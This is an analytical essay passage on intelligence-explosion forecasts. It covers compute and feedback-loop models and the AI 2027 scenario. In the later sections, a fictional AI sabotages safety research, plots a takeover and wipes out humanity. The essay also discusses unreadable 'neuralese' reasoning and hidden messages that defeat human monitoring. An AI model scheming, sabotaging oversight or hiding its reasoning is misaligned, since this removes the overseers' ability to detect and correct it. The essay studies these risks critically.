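These estimates measure different things. OpenAI's researchers found that matching AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, took 44 times less compute seven years later. Alexander reports later research in which the apparent rate of improvement varied tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Researchers have already found most of the easy efficiency gains on an old task, while the most advanced systems still have plenty of room for improvement.

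Even for one type of AI, the rate of algorithmic progress is hard to estimate. Researchers usually compare models from different years and separate the effect of more compute from the effect of better algorithms. Their estimate is too low if the laboratories with the best algorithms also use the most compute, because they then attribute some of the algorithms' effect to compute, and too high if those laboratories use less compute than others. In simple simulations, the error can be as large as a factor of four.

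It is also unclear how fast algorithms would have improved on a fixed stock of hardware, because researchers need chips to test new algorithms, and the supply of chips for experiments grew throughout the years in which these estimates were made. The faster progress on hard tasks could mean that some methods help only in very large training runs, or that hard problems leave more to discover.

In Davidson's model, a limited supply of compute for experiments can slow software research, even when AI does the thinking. If this effect is strong, a chip shortage would reduce both physical compute and algorithmic progress, two of the factors in effective compute. Suppose physical compute stopped growing and algorithmic progress slowed from threefold a year to 1.5-fold. Crossing a 10,000-fold gap in effective compute without AI's help would then take almost 23 years instead of 3.9. If physical compute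 stopped growing but algorithms still improved threefold a year, it would take 8.4 years.

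## Three feedback loops that could each drive an intelligence explosion

Davidson's 2023 model combines software and hardware progress into one total. In a 2025 report for Forethought, he, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill separate the two and look at which parts of AI development could speed themselves up. They identify three such feedback loops and argue that an intelligence explosion could happen even if the best-known loop is too weak to cause one.

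### The loops and their delays

In the *software loop*, AI improves training algorithms, training data and the methods developers use to get more out of a finished model. In the *chip technology loop*, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia (which designs chips), TSMC (which makes them) and ASML (which builds TSMC's most advanced machines). Existing factories can then make better chips, which train and run better AI. In the *chip production loop*, robots build and run the factories, and mine and transport the raw materials, so the number of chips grows too.

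Each loop has a built-in delay. Training a leading model takes about three months, although developers can improve an existing model faster. Factories can start making a new chip design within weeks, but at recent growth rates they would need about a year to make as many chips as already exist. A new factory takes years to build. Better technology might shorten all these delays, but Forethought considers a takeoff lasting minutes, hours or days very unlikely.

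The loops would probably start in order of delay, shortest first. AI companies' software work is entirely digital, and they have complete records of it. Much of the knowledge in chip research passes from master to apprentice, so AI has less data to learn from, and testing an idea often takes a physical experiment. Chip production also needs capable robots, and robotics has advanced more slowly than other parts of AI. Earlier loops would probably keep running as later ones began, so Forethought describes three explosions, the first driven by the software loop, the second by the software and chip research loops, and the third by all three.

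| Explosion | Work that AI takes over | Longest delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | Training a model (months) | 50% | 12 orders of magnitude |
| AI-technology | AI and chip research | Making new chips (many months) | 75% | 18 orders of magnitude |
| Full-stack | AI and chip research, chip production | Building factories (years) | 90% | 23 orders of magnitude |

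### When progress accelerates

Progress accelerates if doubling a loop's input more than doubles its output. Suppose AI has taken over all the software research at a laboratory with a fixed number of chips. In 12 months, it doubles the total amount of research the laboratory has ever done. The laboratory then installs the improved software.

If that doubling of research produced 1.2 doublings of efficiency, the same chips can now run 2^1.2 = 2.3 times as many AI researchers. The next doubling takes twice as much research, which the larger workforce finishes in 12 × 2 ÷ 2.3 = 10.4 months. If the research produced only 0.8 doublings of efficiency, the workforce grows 1.74-fold, and the next doubling takes 13.8 months. If these returns hold, each later doubling takes less time than the one before in the first case and more time in the second.

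| Doubling of total research | Time at 1.2 doublings of efficiency per round | Time at 0.8 doublings per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 10.4 months | 13.8 months |
| 3rd | 9.1 months | 15.8 months |
| 10th | 3.4 months | 41.8 months |

Even a loop below the threshold can cause a burst of progress, because replacing a few thousand people with a much larger AI workforce speeds up research at the start. Forethought would call that an intelligence explosion if the initial jump were large enough.

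Two loops can also pass the test together even if each would fail alone. Suppose AI doubles the total research in both software and chip design, which yields 0.7 doublings of software efficiency and 0.6 doublings of chip performance. Once the new chips are in use, effective compute has doubled 1.3 times, which is enough for acceleration.

### What the estimates rest on

The 50% estimate for software is based mainly on past gains in efficiency. Across several areas of AI, a doubling of research produced between 0.8 and 3.5 doublings of efficiency. After adjusting for other kinds of software progress, Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated 1.2 doublings, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. That range extends so far on both sides of 1 that it can't support much more than even odds.

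Forethought gives the chip technology loop a 65% chance of accelerating by itself. The hardware record behind Davidson's 2023 model supports this possibility, with five doublings for each doubling of research spending. But that spending paid for equipment as well as thinking, so AI that supplied only the thinking would achieve less. Forethought gives the chip production loop an 80% chance. Twice as many robots can build twice as many factories and robots, so even a small improvement in their design would make the loop accelerate, unless raw materials become too hard to extract. This argument is plausible, but it assumes robots that can do every job in the supply chain, which nobody has built.

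The estimates of possible growth are rougher still:

- **Software, 12 orders of magnitude.** If the first AI to match top human experts takes 10²⁹ calculations to train, it will have used about 100,000 times as many as a human brain uses in learning. Closing that gap gives five orders of magnitude. Forethought guesses that software could go another seven beyond the brain.
- **Chip technology, 6 more.** Today's type of chip has room for only about two. The rest would come from approaching Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that ordinary computing needs to erase a bit of information.
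- **Chip production, 5 more.** This assumes that chips run on energy captured on Earth. Capturing all the sun's output would add a further nine.

In recent years, a thousandfold increase in effective compute has produced an improvement about as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. If that continued, software alone would allow four more such jumps. The totals for the larger explosions depend partly on new hardware. If chipmakers never got beyond today's type of chip, those totals would fall from 18 orders of magnitude to 14 and from 23 to 19.

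All these figures leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war. A government that banned large training runs could stop the software loop even if every doubling of research produced three doublings of efficiency. Progress is therefore less likely to accelerate than the table suggests.

### Whether a shortage of chips would stop the software loop

In Davidson's 2023 model, a shortage of chips for experiments could already slow software research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examined how far extra research labour can make up for a lack of compute.

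They measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, σ is the percentage by which firms increase the compute they use per researcher. When σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input sets a limit. With equal weights on the two inputs, research effort is

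F = [½ × compute^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × labour^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

Suppose a laboratory starts with one unit of each input, and AI increases the labour a hundredfold. At σ = 2, research effort rises about 30-fold. At σ = 0.5, it rises to just under 2, and even a million times as much labour would leave it below 2.

Whitfill and Wu then assume that algorithms improve at the rate

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ.

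A is the quality of the algorithms and θ is a constant. If φ is below 1, each further percentage improvement is harder to find than the last. If λ is below 1, researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. Once AI can replace human researchers, the condition for an explosion on a fixed stock of chips depends on σ:

- If σ is above 1, φ + λ must exceed 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, φ + (1 − γ)λ must exceed 1, where γ is the weight on compute.
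- If σ is below 1, φ alone must exceed 1.

For example, φ = 0.4 and λ = 0.7 add up to 1.1, so software progress explodes if labour and compute are substitutes. The doubling test is equivalent and gives λ ÷ (1 − φ) = 1.17 doublings of quality per doubling of research. With σ = 1 and equal weights, the sum falls to 0.75 and there is no explosion. If labour and compute are complements, there is also no explosion, because φ is only 0.4. A φ above 1 is hard to believe, since a constant number of human researchers would then cause an explosion.

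To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, renting chips became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and firms used far more compute per employee, which gives σ = 2.58. On this estimate, a shortage of chips wouldn't prevent an explosion.

Another version of the estimate counts experiments instead of calculations. As the largest models grow, an experiment at a similar scale needs more compute, so the price of each experiment has risen faster than researchers' pay. The estimate then drops to −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

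The data can't show which version is right. Firms don't publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of the compute used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption matters most in the version that counts experiments, because it implies that a firm can run the same number of large experiments every year. The higher estimate is also uncertain. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, it fell to 0.89, which is below the threshold of 1 but too close to be sure that the true value is below it.

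Whether a fixed stock of chips can keep a very large workforce busy depends largely on how well small experiments predict what will work in large models. It can if a test at a thousandth of full scale is usually reliable, but not if most ideas that work in small models fail in large ones.

### Evidence from 2026

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) reviewed the newer evidence and reached a similar conclusion on compute, calling the evidence "mixed". They are more confident that diminishing returns wouldn't prevent an explosion. They cite estimates by Anson Ho and Whitfill of 1.2 to 1.9 doublings of output per doubling of research in three areas of AI. If returns stayed that high after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. Davidson co-wrote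 the paper, so it is not a fully independent check on Forethought's.

They also list obstacles unrelated to returns. Long training runs take time however clever the researchers are, and some tasks may resist automation. Data could also run short, since the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even today's pace of progress after 2028. AI can practise on mathematics and coding problems whose answers a computer can check, but in biology it might have to wait for slow and expensive experiments.

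In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the economist Karthik Tadepalli works out what it would take to overcome the tasks that resist automation. He separates *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from *efficiency*, the amount of research a given chip does on those tasks. He shows that both must improve fast enough for a software explosion.

If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to humans limit research output. Under Tadepalli's central estimate of how far tasks can substitute for each other, AI that can do half of them raises output at most sixfold, even with unlimited copies. If it can do 90% of them, the limit is about 370-fold. If only capability improves, the same AI workforce is spread across more and more tasks.

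Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of research has produced 1.07 doublings of efficiency, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. His estimate for capability is higher, at 3.45 on a comparable scale, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. Both are high enough for an explosion in 49% of his 200,000 simulations, though he warns against reading that as a probability. The outcome depends most on the rate of efficiency progress. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

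The capability estimate rests on an assumption whose uncertainty the interval may not capture. Tadepalli bases the estimate on how quickly AI has progressed to longer tasks in tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. To convert this into a share of research, he assumes that the lengths of real research tasks are distributed like those of METR's 96 test tasks. Real projects may include many more long tasks, in which case AI would take over the work more slowly.

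Tadepalli counts only the compute that runs AI researchers and leaves out the experiments that concerned Whitfill and Wu, so the 49% is not clear confirmation of Forethought's 50%. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists five possible bottlenecks, including the compute for running AI researchers, the compute for testing their ideas and the compute for training new models. A laboratory that can't get more chips has to divide the ones it has among these three uses.

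### Faster research without a software loop

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that technology in general would advance much faster even if the software loop failed and training runs stopped growing. Their argument has five steps:

1. The total research effort that AI could supply is growing about 25-fold a year. Running AI of a given ability gets about ten times cheaper each year, and the compute for running it grows 2.5-fold. Human research effort grows by about 4%.
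2. At some point, probably within two decades, AI will contribute as much research effort as all human researchers.
3. Even if growth slows to fivefold a year after that, AI research effort will increase about ten million times in a decade.
4. Fitting a century of technological progress into ten years takes roughly a thousandfold increase, or 10,000-fold if experiments and equipment slow things down.
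5. AI would therefore bring at least a century of progress in a decade.

The third step is less cautious than it sounds, because MacAskill and Moorhouse stop the growth of training compute but let the compute for running AI double every year, making it a thousand times larger over ten years. They attribute the limit on training to a lack of power, and a thousand times more compute for running AI would presumably need a lot of power too, although firms could spread it over many sites. If the compute for running AI also stopped growing, only the 2.5-fold annual gain from better algorithms would remain. Research effort would then rise about 9,500-fold in ten years, just short of the 10,000-fold increase they require.

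Their growth model shows how much this matters. It makes the growth rate of technology proportional to S^0.75 × A^−2.4, where S is research effort and A is the level of technology already reached. The exponents mean that extra researchers get in each other's way and that new ideas get harder to find. If technology starts out improving at 1.25% a year, the model gives these results:

| | Compute for running AI doubles every year | Compute for running AI stays fixed |
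|---|---|---|
| Growth in research effort | 5× a year | 2.5× a year |
| Progress in a decade, if thinking is the only input | 280 years' worth | 125 years' worth |
| Progress in a decade, if physical labour and equipment matter but don't grow | 170 years' worth | 70 years' worth |

In the last row, thinking has 70% of the weight in research. Even in the least favourable case, technology advances seven times as fast as before. Research therefore speeds up greatly even without more compute, but it may not achieve a full century of progress in a decade.

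All four results assume that algorithms keep improving 2.5-fold a year on a fixed amount of training compute. As with Davidson's model, past rates may not hold once the supply of chips stops growing. If they don't, the right-hand column is too optimistic.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also overstate the margin for error. They claim that human and AI research effort together would still grow much faster than today even if AI progress slowed by a factor of 100. But growth compounds, so 25-fold annual growth is about 4.6 doublings a year, and a hundredth as many doublings would be growth of only 3.3% a year, slower than the growth in human research. Their claim would hold if the slowdown instead meant dividing the 2,400% annual increase by 100, which gives 24%.

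Progress would also be uneven. Mathematics, computer science and fields that can use simulations would gain the most, while particle physics and drug development would still have to wait for experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could reanalyse old data and spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on planning the most useful experiments. That would help a laboratory that chooses its experiments badly, but it wouldn't shorten a ten-year drug trial.

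### Who would gain power

The route to an intelligence explosion affects how much warning people get. Forethought describes a gradual scenario in which only the full-stack explosion works. Progress starts at about the pace of 2020–24 and speeds up as robots build more factories. In a rapid scenario, software improves by at least six orders of magnitude within months, and the resulting AI then shortens the delays in making chips. In a bumpy scenario, software improves quickly by three orders of magnitude and then stalls, which leaves people some time to react before chips catch up.

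MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that faster work on algorithms now could make a later intelligence explosion less sudden, because less room for improvement would remain once AI took over the research. But faster work would also bring powerful AI sooner, leaving people less time to prepare.

In 2025 most of the chips that would power a software explosion were in the United States. Forethought thinks a single company could pull far ahead in such an explosion. An AI-technology explosion would give some influence to Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. In a full-stack explosion, countries that can build quickly, including China and the Gulf states, would matter too.

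The countries involved could easily change. If firms built most of their new data centres in the Gulf, for example, a software explosion might happen there instead. The conclusion that power goes to whoever controls the inputs AI can't quickly replace is more likely to last, but even this depends on the order of events. If one company goes through a large software explosion first, it may be able to design substitutes for its suppliers' products or outbid every other customer, and the suppliers would have less influence than the full-stack scenario suggests.

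Spreading power over more countries doesn't make it more democratic. Forethought thinks authoritarian governments might have an advantage in a full-stack explosion, because they can approve factories quickly and make citizens save more. Chan and colleagues point out that automating the work of government reduces the number of people whose cooperation a ruler needs. That would be true on all three routes, since it depends on what the AI can do, not on how it was built.

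MacAskill and Moorhouse propose distributing data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries. They also think rivals should agree to share the benefits before anyone knows who will win, since most governments would prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. Such an agreement would be easier to reach before a gradual explosion than during a sudden one, when the leader might already know it had won.

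### Whether the loops could fail together

Forethought's estimates suggest that the three loops, like some of Bostrom's paths, are linked. Forethought puts the loops' chances of accelerating on their own at 50%, 65% and 80%. If these were independent, the chance of at least one accelerating would be 96.5%. Its estimate for all three together is lower, at 90%, even though weak loops can also combine into a strong one, which should raise the chance.

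Some failures would affect only one loop. If software research stalls for lack of chips to run experiments on, better chips and more factories would supply the missing computing power. If researchers use up the good ideas in software, there may still be plenty in chip design. If robots stay clumsy, the full-stack explosion doesn't happen, but the other two still could.

All three loops would fail if AI never became good enough at research to replace human researchers. Forethought's percentages assume that AI has already taken over this work, so the 90% is not the overall chance of an explosion. If AI had a 60% chance of getting that far, the overall chance of acceleration would be 54% (90% of 60%), before allowing for regulation or war.

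By late 2026 AI was doing much more of this work than a year earlier. Chan and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that AI completed 26% of its research and development with only high-level supervision in August, up from 1% in March. But they also report that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. Chip designers also have to track down obscure faults, so if AI can't learn to do this, it would hold back both the chip technology loop and the software loop.

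## AI 2027, a scenario written in detail

Forethought's report gives odds for three feedback loops. *AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, tells a month-by-month story about the first, in which AI improves AI software. The story includes companies, spies and a committee vote. Kokotajlo wrote it with the forecaster Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

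In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) of its model Agent-2. A month later, Agent-2's successor, Agent-3, can do all of OpenBrain's coding. By September, Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, but its training has left it with goals that conflict with the company's. Agent-4 sabotages some of the safety research so that it can build a successor loyal to itself. Researchers find suggestive evidence of this, someone leaks their memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to slow development.

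The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain continues development and has superintelligence by December 2027. Robots build factories for two years, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess, OpenBrain returns to a type of AI whose reasoning people can read, and humans stay in control.

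The AI 2027 team thought the race ending more likely. *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about superintelligence, calls the race ending the only realistic one and says the other contains "wildly optimistic miracles". Lifland partly agrees. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview published in August 2026, he says the team tried to write a good ending in which solving the safety problem took longer than a few months, but couldn't make the politics realistic.

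### Compute and coding agents

The scenario's compute figures mostly extend existing trends. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations. By late 2025 OpenBrain has a model trained with 10²⁷ and is building data centres that can train one with 10²⁸, 500 times GPT-4's total. A year later its computers draw six gigawatts and cost $40 billion a year. In August 2027 OpenBrain has 20% of the world's AI compute, and China has 10%.

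Lifland told AXRP that the team could adjust these numbers a little without changing much else in the story. A rough calculation supports this. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, the rate Alexander reports for recent years, a company with half as much as another is only about three and a half months behind (log 2 ÷ log 10.7 = 0.29 years).

The shares of the chips matter more than the totals. If China had 20% and OpenBrain 10%, China might not need to steal anything, and the committee would face a different choice. The concentration of chips also explains why Agent-4 stays inside the company. Lifland argues that an escaped AI could take over only a few chips unnoticed, so it would fall behind the AIs still in the big data centres. That argument would fail if a very capable AI could run on a few ordinary computers.

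The next table shows how much OpenBrain's AI speeds up the company's work on algorithms. A speed of 1.5 means that a week with AI produces as much progress as a week and a half without it.

| Date in the story | AI workforce | Speed of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 assists human researchers | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Each researcher manages a team of Agent-2 copies | 3 |
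| March 2027 | 200,000 copies of Agent-3 do all the coding | 4 |
| June 2027 | 250,000 copies of Agent-3, with people giving high-level advice | 10 |
| September 2027 | 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person | 50 |

In March, the copies of Agent-3 do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders, each working 30 times faster than normal. This speeds up research only fourfold, because OpenBrain also needs chips to run experiments and good judgement about which ones to run. In June, research is ten times faster than normal, but AI as a whole improves only about five times faster, because half of normal progress comes from adding compute, which continues at its usual pace.

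OpenBrain relies on specialised chips to run copies of its AI so fast. Serial speeds have stalled, so the assumption about speed is riskier than the one about the number of copies. More copies running at lower speeds could replace the fast ones if researchers can divide the work, but some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.

### Why the authors chose so much detail

Lifland says the team wrote the scenario because many people claimed that AI might take over, but few had worked through how it would happen. A detailed scenario is less likely to be true than a vague claim, but it gives readers specific steps to dispute. He hoped that readers who doubted a step would write a better version. Some did, but he was disappointed by how few good alternatives appeared.

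The team didn't simply choose the most likely event at each point. Lifland explains that if something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, the most likely event in any given month is that it doesn't happen. But the story runs for 32 months from its publication to the end of 2027, and the chance of at least one such event in that time is

1 − 0.97³² = 0.62, or 62%.

A scenario that always chose the most likely events for each month would contain unrealistically few surprises. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably should have included more, even though critics could then have called each one far-fetched.

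Detail can also make a story seem more likely than it is. The *conjunction fallacy* is the mistake of thinking two things are more likely to be true together than one of them is alone. In a study published in 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told 142 students about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about social justice. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second answer, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

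Professional forecasters made the same mistake. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then suspend relations. The second group's typical estimate was more than three times as high. The invasion gave forecasters a reason for the suspension, which made the suspension easier to imagine, but the invasion was also another condition that had to come true.

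Suppose a scenario has ten details, and each is 80% likely if the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all ten come true is

0.8¹⁰ = 0.107, or about 11%.

Some of the details in *AI 2027* are much less likely than 80%. Lifland recalls that the team gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the exact goals it chose for the AI. If one of the ten details has a 15% chance instead of 80%, the chance of the whole story drops to 2%.

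This is a good reason not to expect the exact story, but a much weaker reason to doubt its conclusion. If a conclusion depends on only three of the ten details, each with an 80% chance, it has a 51% chance (0.8³) however the other seven turn out. It could be more likely if other routes also lead there.

An author who makes this defence should say which details the conclusion needs. For an AI to take control as in the race ending, at least five things have to happen. AI has to take over AI research, its developers have to lose the ability to check its work, and its goals have to conflict with theirs. Nobody can stop it in time, and it has to gain enough machinery to manage without people. At 80% each, that gives 33%, three times the chance of the ten-detail story but still less than even. (The 80% is an invented figure.)

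The biological weapon is not one of the five. Lifland says the team chose it as one possible mechanism, and that once a misaligned AI runs everything and everyone defers to it, the outcome no longer depends on the method. Whether humans go extinct still depends on the AI's goals. Lifland puts the chance that such an AI would kill all humans at less than 50%, since keeping them alive would take very few of its resources.

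The table applies the substitution test to some of the main details.

| Detail in the race ending | Replacement | Does AI still take control? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain's compute | Half as much for every company | Yes, a few months later |
| Superintelligence in 2027 | Superintelligence in 2032 | Perhaps, but people have five more years to prepare |
| Spies copy the model from Nvidia servers | Spies copy it from another company's servers | Yes |
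| One leading company | Three equally advanced companies | Unclear, because rival AIs might expose a misaligned one, but the race could be more reckless |
| Agent-4's exact goals | Other goals that ignore human interests | Yes |
| A biological weapon | Another weapon, or none | Yes |
| Reasoning that people can't read | Reasoning that they can | Less likely |

### The dispute over the date

Some details are hard to change even if the conclusion doesn't depend on them. Lifland says moving superintelligence to 2028 or 2029, or making the takeoff twice as fast or slow, would have meant rewriting a large part of the story. By the time the team published, Kokotajlo's median estimate had already moved later than 2027, but 2027 was still his single most likely year, and it stayed in the text and the title.

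The AI Futures Project published a separate model to explain the date. The model uses METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a person. METR found that this horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024, and every four months after that. In the scenario, the trend speeds up further, so that by March 2027 AI succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that would take a skilled person years.

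Lifland had two reasons to expect the doublings to get faster. An AI better than people at everything should be able to finish tasks of any length, so its horizon must eventually become infinite. He also thinks that an AI able to do a 100-year task has nearly all the skills it needs for a 500-year one, while going from one minute to five requires many new skills. His original model gave a 45% chance to a steady doubling time, 45% to one that shrinks and 10% to one that grows. In the shrinking version, each doubling took about 90% as long as the one before.

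The next table compares the first two possibilities. It starts at 14 hours, METR's latest figure at the time of the interview (for 50% reliability), and assumes that the first doubling takes four months.

| Length of task AI can do | Time needed if every doubling takes 4 months | Time needed if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| One working month | 14 months | 13 months |
| One working year | 29 months | 21 months |
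| 10 years | 42 months | 27 months |
| 100 years | 55 months | 31 months |
| Any length | Never | 40 months |

The bottom figure is the sum of the doubling times in months, 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40. This sum doesn't depend on the 14-hour starting point, so an AI that could only do 14-second tasks would also reach an infinite horizon in 40 months if its first doubling took four.

The blogger titotal made this kind of objection in a June 2025 critique. He argued that AI 2027 had little evidence for its accelerating curve, and that the curve's shape affected the predicted date more than the data did. The table supports him. The two curves are less than two months apart for month-long tasks, too close for noisy measurements to show which is right, but they are two years apart for 100-year tasks.

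Lifland accepted some of titotal's points and changed the model, though he thought the critique was too dismissive of this kind of forecasting. He told AXRP that he had set the curve partly by intuition, and that forecasters can't avoid this until they find a trend that most of them would extend the same way. Someone with different intuitions could therefore use the same data to get a date many years later.

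Lifland also found a mistake in the old model, which assumed that if AI made researchers twice as productive, software would improve twice as fast. This ignores how later improvements are harder to find. The scenario itself accounts for this correctly in one of its boxes, where a hundredfold speed-up makes training costs halve every 3.65 days, but only five or ten times before the improvements run out.

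In July 2025 the AI Futures Project pushed back its median date for a superhuman coder by a year and a half. In December it corrected a misleading graph on the scenario's website and released a new model, the AI Futures Model, which put the full automation of coding about three years later than the old one did, mostly because it assumes less help from AI before that point. The new model ties the time horizon to effective compute instead of the calendar, so progress slows if investment does. It also doubles the weight on the feature that titotal most disliked, giving a 90% chance to some form of accelerating curve.

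The model also has its own test for whether software progress accelerates. Suppose a tenfold gain in efficiency multiplies research effort by 10^M, and the next tenfold gain needs 10^β times as much accumulated research. Progress accelerates if M is greater than β. If M is 0.8 and β is 0.6, for example, research effort grows about 6.3-fold while the research needed grows about 4-fold, so the next gain comes sooner. M depends mainly on how quickly AI gets better at choosing and interpreting experiments, which Lifland says almost nobody has studied publicly.

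After these changes, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to 2030, and Lifland's from about 2031 to 2035. By July 2026, Kokotajlo expected AI research to be fully automated by the end of 2028, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The group has revised the date several times in both directions, but its account of what would happen afterwards has changed much less.

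### How the predictions have held up

Only the early part of the scenario, which is also the part presented with the most confidence, can be compared with events so far. AI 2027 bases its forecasts for 2025 and 2026 largely on existing trends and warns that uncertainty increases substantially after that, once AI begins to speed up its own development.

Alexander and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, judge it mostly favourably. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander credits it with predicting the rise of coding agents in early 2026. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that time horizons appear to be growing faster and faster, as the scenario predicted, but that this is uncertain because METR's tests have become too easy.

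The figures in Lifland's interview suggest more caution about that second claim. He and the host, Daniel Filan, said METR's horizon had risen from about two hours to 14 over the previous year. A sevenfold rise is 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months. That is close to the four-month trend METR had already reported, so it doesn't show further acceleration.

Nobody has a reliable way to check the 50% speed-up that AI 2027 describes for early 2026. METR tried to measure how much AI helps programmers, but many no longer want to work without it, which leaves no baseline for comparison. AI 2027 also put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals, whereas the real companies have been much closer together. Lifland says the team noticed the error before publication but would have had to change too much of the story to fix it.

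Kokotajlo had written an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He meant to continue it to AGI but stopped at 2026. The AI Futures Project admits that the scenario was wrong about many things but lists four correct predictions: AI that reasons step by step in text, better results from letting models think for longer, broad American controls on chip exports, and training runs costing $100 million.

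The list is impressive, but it comes from a group that Kokotajlo leads, and four successes mean less without a count of the failures. The 2021 scenario also ends before AI does much of its own research. Its success is evidence that Kokotajlo can foresee what people will do with growing compute, which helps in judging the first two years of *AI 2027*. It is weaker evidence about 2027, when AI in the scenario starts to do most of the research.

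Kokotajlo based the earlier story on Cotra's method and guessed that training AGI would take about 3 × 10²⁹ calculations. Davidson's later median estimate was about three million times as high. Both numbers fit much the same events up to 2026, so the scenario's success is little evidence for one over the other.

### Neuralese

Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario correctly predicted that AI would reason in text. *AI 2027*, which he wrote with colleagues, predicts that AI will switch from text to *neuralese*, a way of reasoning in lists of numbers that people can't read. In the scenario, OpenBrain gives Agent-3 neuralese in March 2027.

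A language model writes one *token* at a time, usually a word or part of a word, and uses the text it has already written to choose the next one. If it can choose from 100,000 tokens, each one carries log₂(100,000) = 16.6 bits of information. At each step, the model also produces an internal list of several thousand numbers. A list of 4,000 numbers at 16 bits each holds 64,000 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much as the token. With neuralese, the model feeds this list directly back into itself, so it doesn't have to put its reasoning into words.

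Researchers at Meta built a version of neuralese in 2024, but in AI 2027's view, no leading company was using it in its best models when the scenario was written. It attributes this to the cost of training. When a model learns from existing text, a chip can work on every word of a sentence at once, because it already has the words that come before. With neuralese, it has to finish computing the numbers for one word before it can start on the next. AI 2027's guess is that better methods, and more training on tasks where the model has to produce its own text anyway, will make neuralese worthwhile by April 2027.

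That guess depends partly on hardware. Today's AI chips are fast because they do many calculations at once, and neuralese prevents some of them from running in parallel. A chip that could run long sequences of steps quickly would make neuralese cheaper to train, so new hardware might affect how well people can supervise AI as well as how much computing they can afford.

According to AI 2027, the story would hardly change if models learned an efficient artificial language instead of neuralese, or learned to hide messages in harmless-looking English. If their English reasoning stayed mostly honest, AI 2027 says people would notice misalignment much more easily and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". The scenario therefore depends on people being unable to follow the AI's reasoning, but not on neuralese specifically.

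In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and builds Safer-1, which has to reason in English. According to the AI Futures Project, Safer-1 is still misaligned, but it can't plot much without someone reading about it. Researchers compare its reasoning with the goals they intended, try different training methods, and use what they learn to build an aligned successor. OpenBrain also brings in dozens of outside safety experts, cuts off the shared memory that Agent-4's copies used to coordinate, and takes over most of its American rivals' compute, so this ending doesn't isolate the effect of readable reasoning.

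In AI 2027, Safer-1 has readable reasoning but makes research only 20 times as fast, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. A year of algorithmic progress therefore takes 18 days instead of five, and OpenBrain loses its lead over China. A company in a close race would be tempted to choose the faster system.

Readable reasoning also helps only if people act on what they read. Suppose OpenBrain has a 30% chance of catching a misaligned AI that uses neuralese, and the committee has a 50% chance of stopping the AI once it is caught. The AI then gets stopped 15% of the time. If readable reasoning raises the chance of catching it to 90%, it gets stopped 45% of the time. If the clearer evidence also raises the committee's chance of stopping it to 80%, that figure rises to 72%. In the race ending, the researchers already have warning signs, including tests in which Agent-4's safety work improves when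 they add random noise to the model, but the committee finds the evidence too weak to justify losing the lead.

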